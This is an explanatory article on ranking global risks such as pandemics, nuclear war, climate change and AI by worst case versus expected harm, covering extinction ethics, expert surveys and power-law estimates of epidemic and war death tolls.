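# Ranking global risks by their worst case: when it is sound and when it is not

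## What it means to rank risks by their worst case

Risk ranking means putting hazards in order of importance, usually so that a government, insurer or charity can decide which deserve money and attention first. People usually rank hazards such as road accidents and house fires by the average harm they cause. They often rank nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) by the worst harm each could cause, up to the death of everyone alive. This second method produces a *worst-case ranking*. The two methods can produce opposite orders even when everyone agrees on the facts.

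### Expected harm and the tail

A *probability distribution* lists every possible outcome with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. For a fair die, it lists six outcomes, each with a probability of one in six. When the outcomes are amounts of harm that a hazard could do over a stated period, such as the deaths from pandemics between now and 2100, the list is that hazard's *severity distribution*. Its *tail* is the part where the harm is very large and the probability low.

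Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined a risk for engineers as a "set of triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell likewise describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes. She contrasts this with qualitative assessment, which yields only an adjective such as "small" or a judgement that one risk is bigger than another.

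*Expected harm* reduces the whole distribution to one number, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 98% chance of none come to 20 expected deaths. That is the average over many repetitions of the same gamble. It isn't a forecast, despite the name, because the actual toll will be either 1,000 or zero. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, the basic measure is probability times damage, and Kaplan and Garrick's broader definition allows other measures. Other measures can be useful because averaging discards information. A certainty of 20 deaths has the same expected harm as the 2% chance of 1,000.

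Four invented risks show how far apart the measures can lie. All the figures are deaths by 2100.

| Risk | Possible deaths | Expected deaths | Largest possible toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% chance of 100 million, 50% chance of 200 million | 150 million | 200 million |
| B | 10% chance of 600 million, otherwise none | 60 million | 600 million |
| C | 1% chance of 4 billion, otherwise none | 40 million | 4 billion |
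| D | 0.1% chance of 8 billion, otherwise none | 8 million | 8 billion |

Ranking the risks by expected deaths gives the order A, B, C, D, and ranking them by largest possible toll reverses it. D's largest possible toll, eight billion, is roughly the world's present population, so D stands in for human extinction. A is certain to kill at least 100 million people, while D has a 999 in 1,000 chance of killing nobody.

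### Three meanings of "worst case"

The simplest reading ranks risks by their largest possible outcome, and it is the one that reverses the table's order. It ignores probability except to exclude impossible outcomes. If D's probability fell from one in a thousand to one in a billion, its expected toll would drop to eight people, but it would still rank first. Risks with the same maximum also tie, so any two hazards that could conceivably end humanity share first place, however different their probabilities.

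Ranking by a measure of the tail still uses some of the probabilities. For example, the ranker might compare the average harm in the worst 1% of cases for each risk, which analysts call the tail mean. By that measure, C comes first instead of D.

A ranker can also fix a threshold, such as a billion deaths or extinction, and order the risks by their chance of passing it, called the *exceedance probability*. This ranking reflects how likely a disaster is, but it also depends heavily on the threshold. At 100 million deaths, A ranks first with a probability of 100%. At 500 million, A no longer counts and B ranks first with 10%. At one billion, C ranks first with 1%, and at five billion only D is left. Since each of the four risks ranks first at one of these thresholds, the ranking's soundness depends on how well the choice of threshold is justified.

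Engineers often avoid the choice by plotting, for every level of harm, the probability of exceeding it. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates this "risk curve" with a bridge that has a 75% chance of no damage and a 25% chance of damage of at least 50,000 units. The probability falls to 15% at 300,000 units and keeps falling at higher levels of damage.

Expert surveys more often use a single threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defined "catastrophic" harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level between late 2025 and late 2030. Taking "catastrophic" to mean extinction would be a serious misreading, since a million deaths is one eight-thousandth of D's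 toll and the financial criterion requires no deaths.

### The twelve risks of 2015

Published lists of global threats often single out those that could cause extinction. In October 2026, a Lancet Commission found "extinction potential" in two threats to health, according to Dockrill (2026) in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote an influential earlier list, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organisation that works on global governance. They proposed a new category of risks with "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers.

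Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks were extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse, asteroid impact, super-volcanoes, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI, bad global governance and unknown consequences. To qualify, a risk needed published research pointing to the possibility of an infinite impact, and people had to be able to influence either its probability or its effects. The list leaves out tsunamis, because their damage is limited, and nearby gamma-ray bursts, because nobody can do anything about them. Pamlin and Armstrong conceded that none of the twelve was likely to produce an infinite impact directly and that some were physically incapable of it. They included those risks because each could lead to one through a chain of events, by crossing an "infinite impact threshold", a level of damage that might set off a collapse of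 civilisation and, later, the end of it. They tentatively set that level at the relatively quick death of two billion people.

The worst case served here as an entrance test. It could not have served as a ranking as well, because every risk that passes has the same ceiling and the result would be a twelve-way tie. What separates the twelve is the probabilities that the authors went on to collect. For the four risks that people compare most often, they were these:

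| Risk | Chance of crossing the threshold | Chance of infinite impact | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 200 years |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 100 years |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 100 years |
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% | 100 years |

Climate change, nuclear war and pandemics tie at the lower threshold. At the higher one, the figure for a pandemic is a fiftieth of that for nuclear war. The authors attribute this to disease leaving infrastructure and most of the ecosystem intact, which gives survivors more to rebuild with. Climate change ranks above nuclear war partly because its figure covers two centuries, a longer period which the authors chose because emissions take a long time to have their effects. Spread evenly over that period, 0.01% is about 0.005% a century, the same as nuclear war. For AI, the authors gave the same range at both thresholds,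 reasoning that a system able to do the lesser harm would probably be able to do the greater. The range starts at zero, so AI could be at the bottom of the list or, at the range's upper end, at the top by a factor of a thousand.

Pamlin and Armstrong called the numbers "placeholder estimates". The figures for asteroids rest on rigorous calculation from good data, while those for AI rest on what they called "guesstimates by interested experts". They warned that some of the estimates might change by orders of magnitude, so a ranking based on this table is very fragile.

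The same text contains two conflicting principles for how to act. The first is that no gain "can outweigh even a small probability" of an infinite loss, which the authors illustrate with a game of Russian roulette in which the player stakes everybody's life. On that principle, D ranks above A however small D's probability. The second is that a scientific approach must "base our decisions on the whole probability distribution", which would give A's certain deaths their weight. The authors say they do not mean "infinite" literally, and they offer a finite estimate. If humanity lasts another fifty million years, with six billion people per hundred-year lifetime, there will be three quadrillion future people. At $28 million each, they put the loss at $86 sextillion (the multiplication gives 84). But any finite loss can be outweighed if its probability is small enough, so the size of the loss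 cannot justify the first principle. That takes a separate ethical argument, which the authors begin by noting that humanity cannot learn from a mistake that ends it and that future generations have no say in the gamble. They also ask what probability of such a loss society can accept for the present, which is hard to square with a principle on which probability makes no difference.

Their complaint about ordinary practice is better supported. Analysts tend to leave out outcomes with a probability below 5%. The authors wrote that most reports on climate impacts omitted warming beyond five or six degrees from their tables and graphs, although research by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change often put its probability between 1% and 5%. Applying the same cut-off to the invented risks would remove C and D entirely, along with their combined 48 million expected deaths. That is also a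 mistake by the standard of expected harm, which counts every outcome. Including the tail corrects it without requiring anyone to ignore the rest of the distribution.

### The 2023 statement on AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

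The 2023 sentence gives no probability or time period and does not rank the three risks. It also refers only to extinction for AI, but to the whole risk, including mild cases, for pandemics and nuclear war. The difference matters because it is unclear how plausible either pandemics or nuclear war is as a cause of extinction, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*, which still concludes that their likelihood and scale strongly justify efforts at prevention. Someone could accept the 2023 sentence while thinking AI is far more likely than a pandemic to end humanity, or far less likely to kill a hundred million people.

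Stronger readings of the statement appeared the same day. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Bove (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that experts saw threats to survival "on par with" nuclear war and pandemics. Both phrases mean that the risks are roughly equal, a claim the signatories had not endorsed. Within days, one signatory, the security specialist Schneier, objected in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He did not think that AI posed a risk of extinction. He had understood the sentence to mean that AI was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, and so worth taking seriously without panic. A week after the statement was published, the Center for AI Safety described extinction as one of several AI risks, alongside misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation.

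The signatures are still some evidence about the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites them against readers who dismiss AI catastrophe as too improbable or too distant, and so many specialists probably would not have signed if they all considered the chance negligible. But one signatory, Schneier, rejects the extinction risk outright, so the signatures cannot establish whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%. Between those figures, D's expected deaths would range from 8 million to 800 million.

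### Two separate questions

How well a worst-case ranking guides decisions depends on whether the method is a valid rule for making choices and whether anyone can know the inputs it needs. People arguing about global risk can easily confuse these two questions.

The invented risks isolate the question of validity because their probabilities are given. A government that could remove only one of the four, and chose by the largest possible death toll, would remove D and leave at least 100 million certain deaths from A. One defence of that choice is that extinction does more harm than the deaths it causes, because it also prevents every later generation. At 150 billion lives lost, D would equal A in expected harm, and Pamlin and Armstrong's figure of three quadrillion is 20,000 times that. But this defence changes the estimate of the harm without justifying the rule, since D now ranks first by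 expected harm. Defending the rule itself requires a reason to put D first even when all the harm has been counted and weighted by its probability.

Uncertainty about the inputs is a separate problem. If we count only the deaths themselves, D overtakes A once D's probability passes about 1.9%, so underestimating that probability by a factor of nineteen, at about 0.1%, would reverse their order. Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI includes both figures.

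Ranking by the maximum uses no probabilities, but it still requires a judgement about what is possible, which can be just as hard as estimating probabilities. Pamlin and Armstrong recall that, during the work on the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller's rough calculations indicated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. A follow-up study, LA-602, concluded that Teller was wrong but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". Whether atmospheric ignition goes at the top of the ranking or is left off it depends on whether the remaining doubt is enough to count it as possible.

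## Putting different kinds of harm on one scale

Each of the four invented risks only kills people, so they can be compared by number of deaths. Real hazards do several kinds of damage. A pandemic leaves survivors disabled, climate change ruins harvests and wipes out species, nuclear war destroys cities and governments, and AI might take control of society away from people without killing anyone. Ranking these hazards requires a common unit of harm, and the choice of unit can determine the ranking before anyone estimates a probability.

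### Deaths, life-years, money and future lives

Deaths are the easiest unit to understand, but they miss every harm that people survive, and this matters most for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes outcomes that would add nothing to a death toll, including the permanent disempowerment of humanity, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and a comfortable life without purpose because machines do everything better. It also describes futures with more suffering than in all of human history, perhaps among artificial minds, if these can feel. Such a future could be worse than extinction, but a scale that counts only deaths cannot rank anything above the death of everyone.

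A death count also gives the same weight to a death at 85 as to one at five. Health economists correct for this by counting *disability-adjusted life-years* (DALYs), each of which is one lost year of healthy life. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation. Each death adds the years that the person could still have expected to live. Each illness or injury adds its duration multiplied by a weight between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). Someone who dies with 40 years left adds 40 DALYs, and someone who lives for 20 years with a condition weighted 0.3 adds six. DALYs suit pandemics because they reflect both the age of the dead and the lasting illness of survivors. But they measure only health, so lost freedom, extinct species and collapsed governments count only if they make people ill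 or shorten their lives.

The related quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) counts health gained instead of health lost. Turner and colleagues explain that its standard form assumes people are indifferent between one extra year for certain and a 50% chance of two. Accepting that assumption means agreeing to compare risks by their averages.

Measuring harm in money covers more kinds of damage than measuring it in health, and it suits climate change, which floods buildings and cuts farm output. But the analyst has to put a price on each death, and losses in poor countries look small because incomes and property values there are low. Money also fails as a measure in extreme cases. Output might rise while AI took control away from people, and an economic measure would then show a gain. A nuclear war that destroyed markets would leave no prices to measure with.

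Even a purely economic comparison depends heavily on one assumption about values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can accept advanced AI that speeds up growth but also raises the chance of extinction. How much extinction risk the planner accepts depends on *relative risk aversion*, a measure of how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. When it is above one, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast the growth, because welfare has an upper limit and more income can't make up for much risk of losing everything. When it is one or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the tolerance increases with the growth on offer.

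The fourth unit, lost future lives, counts the people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> (ten quadrillion) people if humanity stays on Earth, and one of 10<sup>58</sup> simulated minds if it spreads through space. Harms other than extinction barely count in this unit. If a pandemic killed 100 million people and humanity recovered, the loss would be one hundred-millionth of the lower estimate. The unit also leaves out how good or bad the future lives would be unless the analyst adds that separately.

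Cremer and Kemp object that defining existential risk by lost future value builds one group's ethics into the analysis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. This puts a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, and they recommend studying how extinction could happen separately from how bad it would be. That would help with estimating probabilities, but a ranking by expected harm needs both probability and severity, so anyone making one still has to put some value on extinction.

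### Killing 99% and killing everyone

The best-known argument for placing a very high value on avoiding human extinction comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the second war could prevent almost all of civilised history. Parfit expected utilitarians to agree because of the lost happiness. He also expected agreement from people who care little about sums of happiness but believe that the highest achievements in science, art and justice lie ahead.

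With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills everyone, which is 80 million more. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. For the difference between the two wars to be greater, the future lives that extinction prevents must count for more than 7.84 billion deaths. Pamlin and Armstrong assumed six billion people per hundred-year lifetime. At that rate, about 130 more years of human history would be enough if each prevented life counts as much as a death. The comparison also assumes that the survivors of the first war rebuild. If they were going to die out anyway, killing them would prevent far fewer future lives.

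Parfit was right about what most people think. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports an experiment in which researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public one of five versions of his comparison. In the plain version, which had 80% of people killed instead of 99%, most participants ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater than the step from 0% to 80%. Popular opinion does not settle the ethics, but it shows that a ranking built on Parfit's view will surprise much of the public it is meant to inform.

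Some philosophers also reject the view. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends the position that, other things equal, "human extinction makes things neither better nor worse" than survival. She adapts a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favoured "making people happy" but was neutral about "making happy people". In her version, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. This counts the losses of the eight billion people D would kill, but not those of the descendants they would have had. D's toll therefore stays at eight billion and its expected toll at eight million, so A still ranks first.

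Roberts is answering Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst practically possible outcome. McMahan (1986) faulted a common way of judging nuclear deterrence for ignoring the effects of nuclear war on future generations. As Roberts presents his later argument, nearly everyone accepts that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be miserable, and if that child's interests count before it exists, so do those of a child who would be happy. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists and bears its loss, whereas nobody exists to bear the loss of the happy child who is never born. Her distinction is coherent, and she argues that McMahan cannot simply assume it is false.

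Climate change poses a harder problem for views that count only harm to particular people. Parfit pointed out that large policies change who is born, because they alter who meets whom and when. Most of the people living on a hotter Earth in 2200 would never have existed under a different energy policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy that led to the hotter Earth has made none of them worse off. A strict version of these views would therefore leave much of the long-run damage of climate change out of the ranking, along with the loss of future generations through extinction. Parfit thought there must be some objection to such policies, but admitted he had not found the principle that would explain it.

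### Where extinction overtakes certain deaths

The invented risks show how much hangs on this dispute. Let *L* be the number of deaths that extinction counts as. At a probability of 0.1%, D's expected harm is 0.001 × *L*, and it overtakes A's 150 million deaths when

0.001 × *L* > 150 million, which means *L* > 150 million ÷ 0.001 = 150 billion.

Eight billion of those are people alive today, and the other 142 billion must be future lives that extinction prevents. At six billion lives per century, that is about 24 centuries of further history. Parfit's view that the last 1% matters more than the first 99% requires only 130 years of further history, so someone can agree with him and still rank A above D.

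| Extinction counts as | D's expected harm | Order by expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion deaths | 8 million | A, B, C, D |
| 50 billion deaths | 50 million | A, B, D, C |
| 100 billion deaths | 100 million | A, D, B, C |
| 200 billion deaths | 200 million | D, A, B, C |

D moves from last place to first even though the probabilities and the expected-harm rule stay the same. So we can't tell from the top-ranked hazard alone whether the ranker used a worst-case rule or put a high value on extinction, but the rest of the order can show which. A comes last when hazards are ranked by their largest possible toll, but second when they are ranked by expected harm with a high value on extinction. At 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, D would have the same expected harm as A even if D's probability were only about one in 67 million.

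### How long would humanity have lasted anyway?

These calculations assume that surviving one danger secures the future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that surviving one danger is worth much less if many others persist. His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The values of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving through it, add up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

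Applied to the centuries after D's danger has passed, the formula gives very different futures:

- At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 more centuries.
- At a risk of 0.1% per century, it can expect 0.999 ÷ 0.001 = 999 more.

With six billion lives per century, the first future holds 24 billion lives. Extinction then counts as 32 billion deaths, D's expected harm is 32 million, and D still ranks last. With the second future, which holds about six trillion lives, D ranks first by a factor of 40. A and D switch places at a background risk of about 4% per century. High estimates of extinction risk can therefore lower extinction's rank, although people often cite them as a reason to put it first.

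The same cancellation limits the value of prevention. In *High risk, low reward*, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% has the same value as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Both are worth half as much as one century of human life. The larger cut is more likely to prevent extinction this century, but the future it saves is shorter on average. Eliminating the risk for this century alone could never be worth more than *v*, the value of one century of human life. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar result in an economic model where the chance of extinction works like a discount rate. It reduces the weight of later years, which weakens the incentive to prevent extinction.

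The main response is that the risk may not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", a phrase Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which dangerous technology has arrived before the means to control it. Suppose the century after D's danger also carries a 20% risk, and every later century carries 0.1%. Humanity could then expect 800 more centuries, or 4.8 trillion lives, and D would be first again. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but says it requires a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. By his figures, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, but only a tenth of one century if the danger lasts 50 centuries.

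Thorstad also doubts that the risk will fall so far. Technology created the present danger and will keep advancing, and he thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. He takes more seriously a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer. He objects that the model attributes the risk to consumption, when most of the feared dangers come from technology, and that it assumes societies will spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) responds to the first objection by studying technological development directly. It finds that where risky technology already exists, faster development can lower the total risk, either by bringing protective technology sooner or by making a planner more willing to pay for safety. This doesn't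 answer Thorstad's second objection, because real governments may not behave like that planner.

Even a small chance that the risk will fall can change a ranking. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that Thorstad's reply works only for someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance of ever reducing the risk to nearly nothing. Thorstad concedes much of this in a forum discussion. He agrees that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils makes reducing the risk astronomically valuable again. He presents his argument as one of several that each lower that value by some orders of magnitude. In the example here, a 2.5% chance of the 800-century future, with the four-century future otherwise, is enough to put D level with A, so his argument keeps A first only for someone who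 is more than 97.5% confident that the risk will stay high.

### Capped scales and the 2026 survey of AI experts

Many organisations score hazards on a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The user places each hazard in a cell. The top severity band usually has a lower limit but no upper one, so every outcome above that limit gets the same severity score.

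*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a capped scale of this kind and assigned probabilities to its levels. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. They did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards.

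With current practices, these five risks had the highest average severity:

| AI risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

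The experts expected safeguards to lower the average severity of every risk. With safeguards, they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and power centralisation and inequality at 11% each. The intervals in the table overlap too much to rank these five with confidence. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. Risks with the same average score can also differ in their chance of catastrophe, which ranges from 16.6% to 21.5% among three risks that tie at 3.49.

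The scale's upper limit also hides differences between very large death tolls. The top band for physical harm is "more than 1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity", so a million deaths and eight billion both score 5. All four invented risks fall in this band whenever they cause any deaths. If an outcome without deaths scores 1, A averages 5, B 1.4, C 1.04 and D 1.004. Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, A's score is a thousand times D's, although its expected death toll is only 19 times as large. The cap is itself a value judgement, because it treats extinction as no worse than a million deaths. Even counting extinction as three quadrillion deaths would leave D's score at 1.004.

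The scale's lower levels equate deaths with financial losses at rates that few people would choose deliberately. The third level ends at 99 deaths or $100 million, which is about $1 million per death. The fourth ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. The fifth starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. A loss of $50 billion therefore fits neither the fourth level nor the fifth. The study acknowledges that a level may not represent equal severity across types of harm, and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. It defends the scale as the best available way to compare 24 risks across ten areas of harm.

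Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far below the figures in the table. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes part of the gap to its own lower threshold. The share that reflects real disagreement about AI is unknown, because the Delphi survey had no band that began at 800 million deaths.

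## Estimating the tail from historical records

For real hazards, unlike the four invented ones, analysts have to estimate how likely the largest death tolls are. They can try to do this from history for pandemics and wars, which have killed people often enough to leave a record, but advanced AI has no such record. The estimate depends mostly on the rarest events, and even two thousand years of history include only a handful of them.

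### Power laws and the tail index

Many everyday quantities stay close to their average. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, was only about 60% taller than the average American. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans' heights following a *power law* with the same average. One American would then be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would stand 17 centimetres tall.

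In a power law, multiplying the size of an event by ten always divides its probability by the same factor. The simplest case is the *Pareto distribution*. Every event has at least some minimum size *m*, and the chance that an event exceeds *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)<sup>*a*</sup>.

The exponent *a* is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a fatter tail. At an index of 2, events that are ten times as large are 100 times as rare. At 1 they are ten times as rare, and at 0.5 about three times as rare.

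A Pareto distribution with minimum *m* and index *a* has a mean of *am*/(*a* − 1) when *a* exceeds 1. The mean is twice the minimum at an index of 2 and 11 times the minimum at 1.1. At an index of 1 or below, the mean is infinite, because each tenfold step up in size adds at least as much to the sum as the step before, so the sum grows without limit. Every event is still finite, but the average tends to rise as the record gets longer.

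Averages can mislead even when the mean is finite. At an index of 1.1, events more than *k* times the minimum contribute a share *k*<sup>−0.1</sup> of the mean. That share is one half when *k* is 1,024, and only one event in 2,048, or about 0.05%, is that large. A record of 100 events has a 95% chance of containing none that large. Its average will then be around 5.5 times the minimum, half the true mean. In the other 5% of cases, its average is usually much too high.

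### Fitting the tail above a threshold

Real data seldom follow a power law all the way down, so analysts fit only the largest events. The standard method, *peaks over threshold*, relies on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. If an event passes the threshold, the chance that it does so by more than *y* is

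(1 + *ξy*/*β*)<sup>−1/*ξ*</sup>,

where *β* sets the scale and *ξ*, the shape parameter, is 1 divided by the tail index. A mean exists only if *ξ* is below 1.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies this method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for nearly 40% of all deaths in the dataset.

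The analyst first chooses the threshold. Setting it too low biases the result, because the fit then includes ordinary events that the theorem does not cover, while setting it too high leaves so few events that the estimate becomes very uncertain. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023) call the usual ways of choosing it "highly subjective" in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*. Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 procedures in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* and warn that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in the choice. Cirillo and Taleb chose a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics.

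They then fitted the curve by maximum likelihood, which selects the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. This gave a *ξ* of 1.62, and so a tail index of about 0.62. On the fitted curve, an epidemic that has passed 200,000 deaths has a 19% chance of passing ten million. Five of the 25 epidemics (20%) did so.

The next step is to check that the index stays roughly the same as the threshold rises, as it should if the tail really has this shape. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), Corral fitted a plain power law to the same 72 epidemics and found that it failed this check. The index was 0.34 at a threshold of about 33,000 deaths and kept rising as he raised the threshold. He proposed a *log-normal* distribution instead, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve. Its tail eventually shrinks faster than any power law, so its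 mean is finite. When Corral simulated 72 log-normal epidemics, they produced the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had read as signs of an infinite mean. The log-normal also fitted the data significantly better than the power law unless he kept only the 21 largest events.

This dispute matters less for expected deaths than the contrast between a finite and an infinite mean suggests. With Corral's fitted values, the log-normal has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the recorded average. More than half of that comes from tolls larger than the world's population. Capping those tolls at eight billion lowers the mean to about 14 million, still nearly three times the recorded average. So the recorded average is probably too low on either account.

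Finally, the analyst reports the uncertainty, which for pandemics is large. The standard error of *ξ* is 0.52, so the estimate of 1.62 is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the value below which the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might give a finite mean, though they think their other diagnostics suggest an infinite one. The uncertainty has a large effect on exceedance probabilities. On the fitted curve, an epidemic that passes 200,000 deaths has about a 1.1% chance of passing a billion. With the scale unchanged, lowering *ξ* by one standard error reduces that chance to 0.2%, and raising it by one standard error increases the chance to 2.9%.

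A separate study with more data makes the fat tail more credible. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of which have a known death toll. They measured each epidemic's *intensity*, the share of the world's population it killed per year. Their tail index was 0.71, and the fitted parameters changed little as the threshold varied by a factor of 40. However, intensity differs from death toll, since a disease that spreads for decades can kill tens of millions at a low intensity.

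### Two studies of war

Cirillo and Taleb had earlier used the method on war, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). Their data set covers 565 events with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudicca's revolt of AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. It counts civilians as well as soldiers and includes mass killings by regimes such as Stalin's. For the 331 events above a threshold of 25,000 deaths, the tail index is about 0.67 and *ξ* is four standard errors above 1, so the case for an apparently infinite mean is much stronger for war than for pandemics.

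Cirillo and Taleb also found that conflicts with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and that the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Sixty years without such a conflict is therefore weak evidence that they have become less likely. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the figures do not support the "long peace" thesis that war has declined since 1945.

Clauset reached a similar conclusion from narrower data, the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. By that measure the Second World War killed 16.6 million people, against 73 million in Cirillo and Taleb's data. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset gives an exponent of 1.53. This exponent describes how the probability of each exact size falls as size increases. It is always one higher than the tail index, which is therefore 0.53. A reader who mistook 1.53 for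 the tail index would wrongly conclude that the mean is finite.

Clauset then asked how surprising the long peace would be if nothing had changed. He kept the historical dates of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the record. In 62% of these simulated histories, some period of 64 years or more was as peaceful as 1940–2003, when only five wars exceeded 26,625 battle deaths. If large wars stayed that rare, the peace would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. The model with unchanging rules also gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War.

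A power law that fits the past is more credible if a mechanism explains it. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, found a likely one in yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. A war's death rate could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and falls of the same size were about as common. Repeated multiplication produces a few enormous wars and many small ones. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. A simulation built on these dynamics reproduced the sizes of interstate wars over two centuries, after an adjustment for more intense fighting. The evidence on interstate escalation is thin, consisting of only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts.

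### Unreliable death tolls

Many of the older figures are little more than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb put the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million deaths, with published estimates from 8 to 36 million, and they accept that the true number could be ten times smaller. The high figures come from a fall in the number of people on the tax registers, which may partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors after the rebellion. Historians also group separate campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which turns many smaller events into a single huge one.

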